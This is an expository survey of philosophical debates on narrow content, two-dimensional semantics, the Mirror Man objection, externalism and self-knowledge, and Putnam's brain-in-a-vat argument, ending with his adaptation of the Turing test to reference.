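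When Oscar and Twin Oscar look at a glass of what each calls water, both experience something clear and shiny in front of them. On this view, the experience represents the world as being a certain way, whichever liquid is in the glass. Dretske and Tye would reject line 2, because they think surroundings affect even what experiences feel like.

Line 1 is most plausible for perception. It is less clear that believing something feels like anything in particular, since Oscar can believe that water is wet with his eyes closed and without imagining anything. Some defenders of the argument hold that beliefs and desires also have a distinctive feel, but Putnam's example of the elm and the beech makes this hard to accept. His thoughts about the two trees may have felt different only because the words sound different, and the sound of a word is a poor candidate for the content of a thought.

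### One world considered in two ways

The most developed theory is *two-dimensional semantics*, which the Australian philosophers David Chalmers and Frank Jackson have defended in somewhat different forms. It begins with two questions that are easy to confuse:

- If the liquid in our lakes *is* XYZ, and always has been, is water XYZ?
- If the liquid in our lakes *had been* XYZ, would water have been XYZ?

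If chemists announced tomorrow that they had made a huge mistake and that the lakes contain XYZ, most people would conclude that water is XYZ, not that there is no water. But on Putnam's 1975 account, if the lakes *had* contained XYZ, water would not have been XYZ, because XYZ would have filled the lakes instead of water. In the first case we treat the XYZ world as *actual*, a way things may really be, and in the second we treat it as *merely possible*, a way things might have gone but did not.

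The table applies both ways of considering a world to two sentences. In the H₂O world, which is ours, the lakes contain H₂O, and in the XYZ world they contain XYZ.

| | Taken as actual | Taken as merely possible |
|---|---|---|
| **H₂O world** | "Water is H₂O" is true; "Water is XYZ" is false | "Water is H₂O" is true; "Water is XYZ" is false |
| **XYZ world** | "Water is H₂O" is false; "Water is XYZ" is true | "Water is H₂O" is true; "Water is XYZ" is false |

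Here an *intension* is a function of Carnap's kind, which takes a possible world and returns a truth value for a sentence or an extension for a word. The left-hand column gives each sentence's *primary intension* and the right-hand column gives its *secondary intension*. Let V(u, w) be the truth value of a sentence in world w if u is the actual world, and let @ be the world that is in fact actual. Then the two intensions are:

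primary: w ↦ V(w, w)

secondary: w ↦ V(@, w)

Chalmers (2002), in *The Components of Content*, calls them epistemic and subjunctive intensions, and Jackson calls them A-intensions and C-intensions.

If Twin Oscar drew up the table, his left-hand column would be the same as ours, but his right-hand column would differ because for him the lakes actually contain XYZ. In both rows of that column, he would mark "Water is XYZ" true and "Water is H₂O" false. So Oscar and Twin Oscar share the primary intension of each sentence but not the secondary intension. Unlike Fodor's function, the primary intension has truth conditions, because it is true at some worlds and false at others.

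The table also shows how "Water is H₂O" can be necessary although chemists had to discover it. The sentence is necessary because its secondary intension is true at every world, but we cannot learn that it is true by reasoning alone, because its primary intension is false at the XYZ world. The two columns correspond roughly to Putnam's formulas (1′), which takes the sample from whichever world we are considering, and (2′), which always takes it from the actual world. Putnam thought speakers intend only (2′), whereas a two-dimensionalist uses both.

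Because Putnam's Twin Earth is in our own universe, a person has to know which planet he is on to know which liquid is water. Two-dimensionalists therefore use *centered worlds*, which are possible worlds with a person and a time marked as the center. The belief "I am a philosopher" is true at a world centered on Bertrand Russell writing philosophy and false at one centered on Isaac Newton doing only mathematics.

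Chalmers, in *The Nature of Narrow Content*, tests the idea on his belief that there is water in his pool. The belief is true if the lakes around him and the pool all contain H₂O, and also if they all contain XYZ. It is false if the lakes contain XYZ and the pool contains only a small residue of H₂O. Chalmers regards any description of this pattern, such as "water is the clear, drinkable liquid in common use near the center", as an approximation. He defines the primary intension by the conclusion a person should rationally draw from complete information about a world, and Oscar can reach that conclusion without being able to define "water".

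The theory also handles Pierre. He can coherently suppose that he lives in a world with two cities, a pretty one that the French call "Londres" and an ugly one that the English call "London". Both of his beliefs are true if that world is actual, so their primary intensions do not conflict.

The main difficulty concerns the "complete information", because a description of a world that includes the sentence "The lakes contain XYZ, which is not water" already answers the question. Chalmers therefore allows only neutral words, which duplicates must use with the same meaning, plus words such as "I" and "now" to mark the center. This brings back the problem that troubled the description theory, since critics including Laura Schroeter and Scott Soames doubt that a suitable neutral language exists. Chalmers proposes describing the physical world by its structure, as a network of causes and laws that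 connects basic elements with one another and with conscious experiences. He considers this plausible, though not trivial. His version at least no longer requires Oscar to have the neutral words in his head.

The theory also idealizes our ability to reason. Whatever we can know by reasoning alone is true at every world taken as actual, so if all mathematical truths can be known this way, they all have the same primary intension. Primary intensions therefore cannot distinguish a child's belief that two plus two is four from a mathematician's belief in a difficult theorem.

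### How this revives Lewis's answer to Putnam

In his 2003 lecture *Narrow Content and Representation*, Jackson argues that the Twin Earth story leads to Lewis's conclusion, that the word has one meaning with different extensions, once we spell out how Oscar uses "water". If "water" covers anything watery, or any natural kind that is usually watery, it covers the liquids on both planets. If it refers to *the one* natural kind that is usually watery, it refers to nothing, since Putnam's universe contains two. Oscar's and Twin Oscar's words refer to different liquids only if "water" refers to the watery kind that stands in a certain relation to *us*, the people who use the word.

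But if the word works that way, Jackson argues, the difference in reference does not show a difference in belief. Suppose he and his duplicate each believe that there is an apple on his own head. Their beliefs are about different heads, and one may be true while the other is false. Yet each takes himself to be in the same kind of situation, so their beliefs have the same centered content. Jackson thinks the beliefs Oscar and Twin Oscar express by saying "Water is wet" are alike in the same way.

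An externalist can reply that the beliefs differ because the men have had contact with different liquids, and that neither man is thinking about himself. Jackson answers with an example that involves no contact. Scientists on Earth infer from a gap in their periodic table that there is an undiscovered element, which they call "elusium". Scientists on Twin Earth do the same, but a different element fills their gap. Both elements exist, but neither has ever affected anyone. The two words refer to different elements, and Jackson says that only the difference between the two centers can explain this. The example shows that reference does not always require contact, but it does not show that thoughts about water work the same way, since an externalist can say that "elusium" gets its reference from a description and "water" from samples.

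Burge's English-speaking visitors to Twin Earth were a problem for the view that "water" means the liquid *around here*. Jackson's suggested description, "the generally watery stuff of our acquaintance", avoids this problem because the visitors are acquainted with H₂O, so their word still refers to it on Twin Earth. Burge would still deny that Oscar's belief about water involves Oscar, and the apple example does not settle that question.

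If the theory is right, each of Putnam's two assumptions is true of a different component of meaning. A person's inner state fixes a primary intension, as assumption (I) requires, but the primary intension gives an extension only when we add a center. The secondary intension determines an extension by itself, as (II) requires, but a person's inner state does not fix it. As Putnam claimed, no single component satisfies both assumptions. The theory weakens his reason for preferring his solution, however, because a two-dimensionalist can agree that "water" and Twin Earth's "quaxel" differ in meaning, since their secondary intensions differ, and still hold that Oscar and Twin Oscar think alike.

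Chalmers assigns both intensions to thoughts as well as sentences. Jackson assigns both to sentences but thinks a belief has only the centered content. In his example, he hears an unknown man talking on the phone behind a partition and decides to call him "Harry". The sentence "Harry is on the phone" has a new secondary intension, because "Harry" picks out that man in every possible situation. But naming the man has not changed what Jackson believes about the next room.

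### Can a primary intension include the experts?

Oscar cannot tell elms from beeches, so he could not identify the elms in a world from a complete description of its trees alone. He would also have to learn which trees other people call "elms", and he should then conclude that those trees are the elms. The primary intension of his word is therefore roughly *the trees that the people I got the word from call "elms"*. It picks out elms on Earth and beeches on a planet where the two words are switched, and his duplicate there shares it.

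Burge's patient fits the same pattern. If he learned everything about how the doctors around him use "arthritis", he should conclude that he does not have it in his thigh, but in the other community he should conclude that he does. So his belief can be false in one community and true in the other, as Burge said, while its primary intension stays the same. The approach also explains how Oscar can wonder whether a beech is a *Buche*, since English and German speakers might have used the two words for different trees. Chalmers's rules allow all this because they exclude deferential words only from the *description* of a world, and the thought we are evaluating can still be deferential.

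Building deference into primary intensions has some odd consequences. A thought that is true at every world taken as actual should be knowable by reasoning alone. On this account, Oscar's thought that elms are the trees people call "elms" is true at every such world, although it looks like an ordinary fact about English that he had to learn. A forester who recognizes elms by their leaves also has a different primary intension from Oscar's, so when both believe that the elms are dying, they share only the secondary intension. Chalmers accepts that primary intensions can vary among competent users of a word, and he assigns them to each person's concepts, not to words in general. Primary intensions therefore cannot replace what Putnam called social meaning.

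The hardest case is Cappelen and Deutsch's rebel, who refuses to defer to any expert but still refers to elms. Chalmers can say that a primary intension reflects what the rebel rationally *ought* to conclude from complete information, whatever he would actually say. But then something inside the rebel must make other people's use of the word relevant to his own, and it is hard to see what that could be if he is unwilling to follow them. So deference can probably be built into the primary intensions of speakers who would accept correction, but it is less clear that this can be done for everyone who shares the word.

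### Mirror Man

In 2018 Juhani Yli-Vakkuri and John Hawthorne published *Narrow Content*, a book that tries to refute all these theories at once. They do not deny that something about thoughts is narrow. A theory could assign every thought the content that two plus two is four, and duplicates would then always share content, but the assignment would be useless. As Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne (2020) explain in *Précis of narrow content*, the debate becomes interesting only when we require narrow content to be useful in some way. One basic requirement is that the content, together with the circumstances in which someone has the thought, determine the thought's actual truth value.

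The book defines narrow content strictly. Two thoughts must have the same narrow content if they share all their *qualitative* features, which are all the features of a thought and its place in the thinker's inner life that we could describe without naming any particular person or thing.

The next question is what the "circumstances" have to include. Suppose two duplicates sit in identical offices in the same world, and each thinks "I am in room 250". One is right, and the other is in room 251. So the circumstances must include the thinker as well as the world. In another example, Loop Lady has an inner life that repeats forever, and a thought of hers can be true in one cycle and false in the next. So the circumstances must also include the time. Circumstances made up of a world, a thinker and a time are called centered worlds, which Lewis, Jackson and Chalmers had already used.

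According to the book, centered worlds fail for Mirror Man. The left half of his brain is an exact mirror image of the right half, but his surroundings are not symmetrical. The philosopher Kit Fine stands on his left, and a perfect wax copy of Fine stands on his right. Each half of his brain has a thought he would express as "Kit is human", and each uses its own mental name for the figure on its side.

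1. The two thoughts are alike in every qualitative inner respect.
2. So they have the same narrow content.
3. Narrow content, together with a world, a thinker and a time, determines whether a thought is true.
4. The two thoughts occur in the same world, in the same thinker and at the same time.
5. So both thoughts are true or both are false.
6. But the thought about Fine is true, and the thought about the wax figure is false.

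One could build a similar case for water, recreating Twin Earth within a single symmetrical thinker who has encountered only H₂O on his left and only XYZ on his right.

A defender of narrow content could add the thought itself to the circumstances, so that the same content is true relative to one thought and false relative to the other. Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne reply that this makes the demand about truth too easy to meet, because we could then give every thought the same content and attribute all differences in truth to the circumstances.

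They also argue that narrow content cannot explain which thoughts are connected by reason alone. If Mirror Man thinks "Kit is human" with the left half of his brain, he cannot rationally deny that thought, but he could rationally deny the matching thought on the right. If both thoughts have the same narrow content, that content cannot explain the difference. This is a problem for the motive that Pierre's case provided, which was to explain why a rational person can fail to notice a contradiction.

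### Replies to the attack

Jerzak (2020), in *Review of Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne's Narrow Content*, calls Mirror Man a "formidable stumbling-block" for internalists. Some replies challenge the story itself. Left and right may differ qualitatively, so that the two thoughts are not exactly alike, or, as Anandi Hattiangadi suggested, the two halves of the brain may be two thinkers. These replies have limited force, because the book also offers examples that do not depend on mirror images or separate halves of a brain. Jackson and Stoljar (2021), in *Reflections on Mirror Man*, distinguish five interpretations of the case and argue that none of them refutes internalism. Sawyer (2020), in *The nature of content*, objects that many of the book's arguments involve indexical thoughts, such as those we express with "I" or "that", and are irrelevant to whether other thoughts have narrow content. In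 their reply, *Indexicality, de re belief, and narrow content* (2020), Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne grant that the distinction between indexical and other thoughts is not prominent in the book.

Another reply is to assign a content to the whole person instead of to each thought. Mirror Man would then have one picture of the world, with two similar figures in it, and we would not have to say which of two identical contents is true. In *Comment on Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne, Narrow Content* (2020), Byrne also prefers to start from the thinker, although he thinks a more traditional framework strengthens the case *against* internalism. In *Reply to Byrne* (2021), Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne argue that contents for individual thoughts suit the usual aims of internalists better. But they concede that some of their objections to the alternative were not decisive, and they describe a version of it that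 Mirror Man does not threaten. They have a point about internalists' aims, since Fodor wanted to explain why Oscar walks to the well by citing a particular belief and a particular desire, and a single content for Oscar's whole mind does not provide these.

Chalmers's reply is the most important, because he accepts much of the argument. In his 2018 review of *Narrow Content*, he agrees that Mirror Man refutes theories based on ordinary centered worlds. He had already drawn a similar lesson from David Austin's example of a person who sees matching red dots on the left and right and thinks "That is red" about each. But he denies that the argument favors externalism. He imagines a symmetrical man in a symmetrical galaxy, with a Kit on each side. Someone outside the galaxy observes only one Kit, so the man's thought "Kit is being observed" is true of one and false of the other. By the same reasoning,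 content would have to depend on something outside the galaxy, which is absurd. Chalmers concludes that the content of a thought can depend on *particular* things, not only on their qualities, and that these things may be inside the thinker.

On Chalmers's view, Mirror Man's thoughts could be about *the cause of this experience* and *the cause of that experience*, where the experiences are different events in his own mind. The thoughts then differ in content although nothing in his surroundings helps to fix their contents. But Oscar's and Twin Oscar's experiences are also different events. If Oscar's thought is about the liquid that causes *these* experiences, and Twin Oscar's is about the liquid that causes *those*, the two men do not strictly share a content. They have contents of the same form, each built around the thinker's own experiences. Chalmers accepts this and thinks the view is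 still internalist enough to be interesting, since neither the lakes nor the community helps to fix what a person thinks.

Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne call such contents "quasi-narrow" and suspect that the notion is too permissive to be of much interest. If a theory may use any particular thing inside the thinker, it is easy to construct an assignment of contents that gets all the truth values right. Bourget and Mendelovici (2021), in *Is Narrow Content's "Narrow Content" Narrow Content?*, reply that the book omits the most important requirement, that a thought must actually *represent* its narrow content. An arbitrary assignment does not meet this requirement, so the claim that people have contents determined from within is neither empty nor refuted by the book. This is a good answer to the charge of triviality, but it does not settle which contents our thoughts represent, which is what externalists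 and internalists disagree about.

The book raises a serious problem for Chalmers's proposal. The thought "Derek Parfit is popular if and only if Derek Parfit is popular" seems certain without any investigation. But if each occurrence of the name is about the cause of *that very occurrence*, the two might have different causes, and the thought would not be certain. Chalmers suggests that the content should involve the mental word and not its separate occurrences. Both occurrences of "Derek Parfit" belong to one mental word, so they share a content, while Mirror Man has two mental words for the two figures beside him. Pierre would also have two, one for "Londres" and one for "London", which is why he can doubt that Londres is pretty if and only if London is.

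## Knowing what one thinks if surroundings help fix it

One attraction of narrow content is that a person could apparently know it just by thinking. It is harder to see how anyone could know wide content this way. If Burge is right, Oscar's thought that water is wet differs from Twin Oscar's, yet neither man could notice the difference by examining his own mind. Oscar needs evidence to find out what his neighbor is thinking, but he does not seem to need any to find out what he is thinking himself. If the chemistry of the lakes helps make his thought a thought about water, perhaps he would have to study that chemistry to know what he thinks. If other people's use of a word helps too, he might also have to find out how they use it.

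The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism and Self-Knowledge* (2013, revised by T. Parent in September 2024) calls knowledge that needs no empirical investigation *armchair* knowledge. Philosophers in this debate also call it "a priori", although it includes what people know by introspection. Nobody claims that it is infallible, since people make mistakes about what they believe and want. *Compatibilists* hold that externalism leaves armchair knowledge of our own thoughts intact, and *incompatibilists* deny this.

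Oscar does not need to know the facts that make his thought a thought about water in order to know that he is thinking about water. The quickest argument for a conflict between self-knowledge and the view that surroundings help fix thought is that he does, but even philosophers who see a conflict reject this argument. Boghossian (1989), in *Content and Self-Knowledge*, points out that we can know a coin is round without knowing the arrangement of molecules at its edge that makes it round. McKinsey (1991), in *Anti-Individualism and Privileged Access*, notes that Oscar can know he exists without first knowing that his mother did.

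Davidson thought that the worry confuses thoughts with our descriptions of them, since a thought can be in the head even if we describe it by relating it to a liquid outside. McKinsey replied that this secures too little self-knowledge. For all Davidson had shown, Oscar might know only that some episode is occurring in him, and not that it is a thought rather than a case of indigestion. But Oscar seems to know that he is thinking *that water is wet*.

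### A thought that contains the thought it is about

Burge gave a better reply in 1988. If Oscar judges, "I am thinking, with this very thought, that water is wet," his judgment must be true, because thinking that water is wet is part of making it. Whatever gives the thought its content also gives the judgment its content. So when Twin Oscar says the same words to himself, he correctly judges that he is thinking that twater is wet. Neither man has to know any chemistry. Similarly, a city dweller who says aloud "I am now saying the word 'elm'" cannot be wrong, even if he could not tell an elm from a beech.

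Burge called such judgments *basic self-knowledge*, and they cover very little. "Thinking" here means only having the content in mind, so Oscar can still be wrong when he judges that he believes, or fears, that water is wet. The guarantee also holds only while the thought is occurring. Boghossian notes that we ordinarily have a thought and know a moment later what it was. The later judgment does not contain the earlier thought, so Burge's account does not explain how we get it right.

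Boghossian also argued that knowing our own minds is an achievement that requires some kind of evidence. People can pay more or less attention to their thoughts, adults report their thoughts better than children do, and everyone is sometimes wrong about their own. These are good reasons to doubt that self-verifying judgments are typical of self-knowledge. But Burge needs only one secure example to refute the claim that externalism rules out all armchair knowledge of content.

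### Moved to Twin Earth without noticing

Burge and Boghossian both discuss a case known as *slow switching*. While Oscar sleeps, secret agents carry him to Twin Earth. He wakes up, notices no difference and goes on with his life. At first his word "water" still refers to H₂O, so he is wrong when he calls what comes out of the tap "water". Most externalists think that after years of drinking XYZ and talking about it with his new neighbors, his word comes to refer to XYZ.

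It is unclear when Oscar's concept switches. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Variations on Slow Switching* reports Jane Heal's observation that in his first days on Twin Earth, Oscar would explain "water" using a mix of samples, such as last week's bath on Earth and the glass now in front of him. She suggests that the switch is complete when samples he remembers from Twin Earth have replaced those from Earth as the standard for the word. It is also unclear whether he loses his old concept or gains a second one that he cannot tell from the first. Boghossian assumed for simplicity that the new concept replaces the old.

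He then used the case to repair the quick argument. A person can usually know that the coin in her hand is a dime without ruling out that it is counterfeit. But if there are many counterfeits in the area, she must be able to rule this out to know it is a dime, even if she has never heard of the counterfeits. Philosophers then call the counterfeit a *relevant alternative*. If someone keeps moving Oscar back and forth between the planets, the possibility that he is thinking about the other liquid becomes relevant, and he cannot rule it out by reflection alone. Boghossian concluded that Oscar does not know what he is thinking.

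The obvious reply is that people don't actually get moved between planets. Ted Warfield argued that the case shows only that people *could* lose their self-knowledge if externalism is true, not that they have lost it. Peter Ludlow answered that more ordinary switches are common. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates his point with "chicory" and "endive", which swap meanings between British and American English. An American who settles in London and cannot tell the two plants apart may come to use "endive" for a different one without noticing. But each such switch affects only a few words, and an incompatibilist needs a reason to doubt that we know our thoughts in general.

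Kevin Falvey and Joseph Owens gave a more interesting reply, which applies even to a man whom someone really is moving between Earth and Twin Earth. The woman's belief falls short of knowledge because she would still have believed that the coin was a dime if it had been a counterfeit. But if Oscar's thought had been about twater, his belief about that thought would have changed too, and he would not have believed that it was about water. So, unlike the woman when there are counterfeits around, he is not right by luck.

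This reply succeeds for self-verifying judgments, but it requires conceding that although Oscar knows he is thinking that water is wet, he cannot tell by reflection alone whether he would have the same thought on Twin Earth. Falvey and Owens called this missing ability *comparative* knowledge of content, and most compatibilists agree that externalism takes it away.

### The argument from memory

Boghossian had a second argument, meant to show that Burge's self-verifying judgments are not knowledge at all. Burge had granted that if Oscar later learned of the switches and wondered which liquid he had been thinking about the day before, he might not know. Boghossian found this puzzling. In the form that Ludlow gave it, the argument compares Oscar before and after a switch:

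1. If Oscar forgets nothing, he knows after the switch whatever he knew before it.
2. Oscar has forgotten nothing.
3. After the switch, Oscar does not know that he once thought that water is wet.
4. So he did not know it before the switch either.

Compatibilists have attacked every premise. Against line 1, Anthony Brueckner pointed out that people can lose knowledge without forgetting anything. A driver who knows that there is a barn nearby may enter a county full of fake barn fronts. He has forgotten nothing, but he no longer knows that there is a barn nearby. Being switched may undermine Oscar's knowledge in the same way.

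Ludlow came to reject line 1 for a different reason. He suggested that memory supplies information in terms suited to the present surroundings. If Oscar believed on Earth that people can drown in water, he will recall on Twin Earth that they can drown in twater, which is more useful to him there. But some of his memories then become false. "As a child I loved water" was true when Oscar said it on Earth, but after the switch he would be claiming to have loved a liquid he had never tasted. Brueckner thought that Oscar would then have forgotten something, which contradicts line 2. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this view of memory has lost support in recent years.

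Burge rejected line 3. He held that memory preserves the content of earlier thoughts, so Oscar on Twin Earth still remembers thinking about water, though he cannot tell this from having thought about twater. This is the most natural reply if Oscar gains a second concept and keeps the first, but not if the switch destroys the first. Heal's discussion suggests that neither description of the switch is always right. Suppose Oscar says that water is all he drinks now, but that years ago he drank water fortified with gin. For the comparison to work, "water" must refer to one liquid throughout, and we can equally well take it to be the liquid he drinks now or the one he remembers.

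In *Slow Switching And The Psychology Of Memory*, Richardson argues that both sides of this debate have overlooked scientific work on memory, and uses that work to answer Boghossian. Experiments suggest that people partly rebuild the past from what they now know, which fits Ludlow's picture better than Burge's. But memory experiments alone cannot show which liquid a memory is about, because that depends on the theory of content.

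Whichever premise is false, the argument does not show that Oscar never knew what he was thinking, because it depends on the assumption that a loss of knowledge must have happened in his head. An externalist has no reason to grant this.

### Reasoning with thoughts one cannot tell apart

In the 1990s Boghossian developed a different objection, which targets the concession about comparative knowledge. An opera lover named Peter once saw Luciano Pavarotti swim in Lake Taupo in New Zealand. Later, without his noticing, someone moves him to Twin Earth, where he goes to hear Twin Pavarotti sing. He reasons that Pavarotti once swam in Lake Taupo, that the singer he heard yesterday is Pavarotti, and therefore that the singer he heard yesterday once swam in Lake Taupo. If his first thought is about one man and his second is about another, the argument is invalid, like arguing that money is in banks,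 banks are beside rivers, and therefore money is beside rivers. Yet Peter seems rational, and he could not find the mistake by thinking harder.

One reply is that after the switch both thoughts are about Twin Pavarotti, so the reasoning is valid and the first premise is a false memory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Problem with Critical Reasoning* reports that several externalists, including Burge, have denied in this way that Peter is thinking of two men. Parent proposes instead that Peter tacitly assumes the man he saw swimming is the man he heard singing. This is false, but a rational person can reason from a false assumption. Parent's answer is better because it locates Peter's mistake in his beliefs about the world, as an ordinary observer would. Critics have worried that each tacit assumption would then need another to interpret it.

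Externalists have to abandon the idea that we can always tell by reflection whether two of our thoughts have the same content. Internalists would like to keep this idea, but their view does not guarantee it. Boghossian pointed out that many internalists explain a thought's content by its causal role, meaning what produces it and what it leads to. On this account, a thought about water differs from a thought about gin because the two have different causes and effects, and nobody can observe all of a thought's causes and effects by reflection. He therefore regarded the difficulty as a paradox for nearly every current theory of content, but he did not conclude that people fail to know their own minds.

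### McKinsey's argument

McKinsey's argument does not depend on switching, and it does not assume that Oscar must learn about his surroundings *before* he can know his thoughts. It asks what Oscar could work out afterwards:

1. Oscar knows without investigation that he is thinking that water is wet.
2. He knows without investigation that if he is thinking that water is wet, then water exists or there is a community with a word for it.
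3. So he can know without investigation that water or such a community exists.

The conclusion looks absurd because geographers and chemists had to investigate the world to learn such facts, while Oscar has only examined his thoughts and drawn an inference. McKinsey left open which external facts the thought requires, and Boghossian and Jessica Brown later proposed that it requires either water or a community. Line 1 is ordinary self-knowledge. Line 2 seems to follow from externalism, since philosophers defended externalism with thought experiments that anyone can carry out by reasoning alone. If line 3 is false, we have to give up either self-knowledge or externalism.

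Descartes could doubt that he had a body without doubting that he existed, and he inferred that he could exist without one. Burge thought this inference was a mistake and that incompatibilists repeat it, since a thought may depend on physical things even if nobody can deduce their existence from it. Similarly, perhaps Oscar could not have existed without his mother, but he cannot deduce her existence from his own. McKinsey answered that this kind of dependence would make externalism trivial. Without his mother Oscar could not have had a headache either, so his headaches would count as "wide" too. McKinsey concluded that externalism must be a claim about what we can deduce from the fact that someone has a certain thought, in which case Oscar can make the deduction himself.

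### Does a thought about water require water?

The first reply is to deny line 2. Brueckner showed that McKinsey's dilemma leaves out a possibility. Oscar's headaches and his thoughts about water both require that his mother existed, but only the thoughts about water might also require that water exists. An externalist can therefore claim that content depends nontrivially on surroundings and still hold that we can discover what a particular thought depends on only through investigation.

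The thought experiments also do not fully support line 2. Ball argued that they do not show that contact with water is the only way to acquire the concept of water, and Burge allowed that a solitary person might acquire it by constructing a theory of H₂O molecules.

Brown replied that this possibility makes no difference to someone who knows that he has no such theory. She applied the same reasoning to a word like "sofa". Suppose Oscar does not know whether a broad, overstuffed armchair counts as a sofa. If there is a right answer, and nothing in his own mind determines it, then the practice of other speakers must determine it. He could thus deduce that other speakers exist. Brian McLaughlin and Michael Tye objected that a solitary thinker's concept might be vague, so that there is no right answer about the armchair. Brown later conceded that Oscar cannot tell by reflection alone whether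 he is ignorant of the right answer or there is none, which undermines the deduction.

The same reasoning applies to "water". On Earth, the word applies to things because of their hidden structure, but on Dry Earth, where the lakes are an illusion, it would probably apply to things because of their appearance. Nobody can discover by reflection which of these is true of his own word. Oscar can know by reflection that if his word got its content from samples of a real liquid, then that liquid exists, but he can't learn from this whether the lakes are real.

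Brie Gertler objected that line 1 then fails as well. If Oscar cannot tell his concept from the one people on Dry Earth have, he does not know that he is thinking about *water*. But this objection again relies on the idea that Oscar needs comparative knowledge to know what he is thinking. Compatibilists who already accept that we lack such knowledge concede nothing further by denying line 2, and their reply to McKinsey seems to be the best one.

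### Does the knowledge carry over?

Martin Davies and Crispin Wright grant the first two lines but deny that Oscar can use them to learn the third. Suppose a woman glances at a coin, sees that it is a dime and infers that it is not a counterfeit. The inference is valid, but she cannot have learned from it that the coin is genuine, because her glance is a good reason to believe it is a dime only if she may already take for granted that it is not a fake. Davies and Wright call this a failure of *transmission*, because the justification for the premises does not pass to the conclusion through the inference. They think Oscar is in the same position, since he can be sure he is thinking about water only if he takes it for granted that water exists.

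Their diagnosis explains why nobody would find McKinsey's inference reassuring, but it raises the question of what entitles Oscar to take the existence of water for granted. If only experience does, line 1 is no longer armchair knowledge. Wright answers that we have a default right to trust such judgments, as we trust our eyes, until we find a reason for doubt. Brown, Sarah Sawyer and Brueckner objected that this grants the very thing that was puzzling, that someone could have *any* justification for line 3 without investigation. McKinsey similarly argued in later papers that he does not need the inference to create a justification, only that a person who is justified from the armchair in believing something is also justified in believing what follows from it (described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Externalism and Self-Knowledge*).

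### Giving up line 1 or accepting line 3

Some philosophers would rather give up line 1. Pierre Jacob thought it backward to test externalism against a traditional picture of introspection that few people still accept. Psychologists have found that people are often wrong about their own reasons and motives, but this does not show that Oscar is wrong about what he is thinking at this moment. Alex Byrne notes that even if McKinsey's argument forced Oscar to give up line 1, Oscar might still know his own thoughts better than anyone else does, though not by a special method that only he can use.

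The remaining option is to accept line 3. Sawyer did so in 1998, and many readers took her argument as a proof that the external world exists. She rejected this reading. She thought Oscar's justification for believing in water is real but easily defeated, and too weak to answer a skeptic.

Line 3 is also less strange than it looks, because "without investigation" can mean without *new* investigation or without relying on experience at all. Oscar needs no new investigation to know that there is water, since he has been drinking it all his life. Bill Brewer argued that having the concept of water already requires being able to pick out samples of it by perception. On his view, Oscar learned that water exists before he could think about it, so McKinsey's inference only leads him to something he already knew. But then Oscar's knowledge of line 1 also depends on experience, and he does not know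 it "without investigation" in McKinsey's sense.

An inhabitant of Dry Earth could go through the same three lines in the same words. Her conclusion would be true because her neighbors share the word "water" with her, even though the lakes around her are an illusion. So even if Oscar accepts line 3, he cannot tell without investigating the world whether his own lakes are real. Putnam's argument that we could not always have been brains in a vat is meant to establish more without such investigation, and it relies on what our words could refer to rather than on introspection.

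## Brains in a vat and machines that use words

Putnam opened *Reason, Truth and History* (1981) with an ant whose track in the sand happens to look like a caricature of Winston Churchill. The ant has not drawn Churchill, because it has never seen him and did not intend to draw anything. Putnam held that the same is true of words and mental images. People on a planet without trees might look at some spilled paint and form a mental image exactly like our image of a tree, but they would not be thinking of trees. An image or a word needs the right connection to a thing to refer to it, and its shape or feel alone does not supply that connection.

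Putnam applied this premise to two imaginary cases, a brain whose experiences have always come from a computer and a machine that can hold a conversation but do nothing else.

### A brain that has always been in a vat

A brain floats in a vat of nutrients, and a computer sends its nerves the same signals that a body would. Everything seems to the brain just as it would to a person with a body. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Brain in a Vat Argument* describes how skeptics use this possibility to argue that I do not know that I have hands. If I knew that, they say, I would also know that I am not a brain in a vat, and I do not know this. Putnam rejected the last claim because he thought I can know that I am not such a brain by considering what my words could refer to.

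In his version, no scientist put the brains in the vat. They have always been there, and the machinery that tends them came about by chance. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A word refers to a kind of thing only if the person using it has the right connection to things of that kind.
2. A brain that has always been in a vat has never had any dealings with vats, and neither has anyone it learned its words from.
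3. So the brain's word "vat" does not refer to vats. At most it refers to whatever in the computer's program gives the brain its experiences of seeming to see vats.
4. So when the brain thinks "I am a brain in a vat", its thought is true only if it is a brain in a vat *within the illusion*. Within the illusion it has a body and walks around, so the thought is false.
5. If I am not such a brain, my word "vat" refers to vats, and "I am a brain in a vat" is false when I think it.
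6. So whichever I am, the sentence is false when I think it.

Putnam compared "I am a brain in a vat" to "I do not exist", which is false whenever someone thinks it. He argued that a brain in a vat could not correctly think that it was one, not that the laws of physics rule out such brains.

Line 6 is about a sentence, but the skeptic's question is about the world. To conclude that I am not a brain in a vat, I also have to know that my sentence "I am a brain in a vat" is true if and only if I am one. Anthony Brueckner added this seemingly trivial premise to the argument. Many critics object that if the argument worked, we would no longer know what our own words mean, since their meaning would depend on causes we cannot check. Ludwig (1992), in *Brains in a Vat, Subjectivity, and the Causal Theory of Reference*, denies that this follows. Burge's account of self-knowledge suggests why, since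 Oscar can truly say "My word 'water' refers to water" without studying his lakes.

But this knowledge is limited, because a brain in a vat can say just as truly that its word "vat" refers to vats, in its own sense of the words. The American philosopher Thomas Nagel therefore thought that Putnam had only changed how a skeptic must put the worry. Instead of saying "Perhaps I am a brain in a vat", she can say that perhaps she lacks the concepts to think the truth about her situation.

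The argument also covers only brains that have always been in vats, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Brains in a Vat* makes clear. Suppose surgeons moved your brain to a vat last night. You learned the word "vat" in the ordinary way, so it still refers to vats this morning. If you think "I am a brain in a vat", you are right. If externalists are correct about people who move to Twin Earth without noticing, your words might come to refer to features of the program after some years. The same sentence would then be false, although you would still be in the vat. A skeptic can use the recent case to argue that you do not know you have hands. The case casts less doubt on your general picture of the world, because you would still be right that trees and other people exist.

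Putnam made the machinery arise by chance because, if a programmer who knew about vats had written the brain's experiences, someone could argue that its word "vat" refers to real vats through the programmer. Machines that get their words from people raise the same question of whether their words refer to things through those people.

### A machine that only exchanges sentences

In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed a test of whether a machine can think. A judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person, and the machine passes if the judge cannot tell which is which. Putnam adapted this into a test for reference, in which the judge tries to find out whether an unseen partner's words refer to the same things as the judge's. He concluded that a machine could pass without referring to anything.

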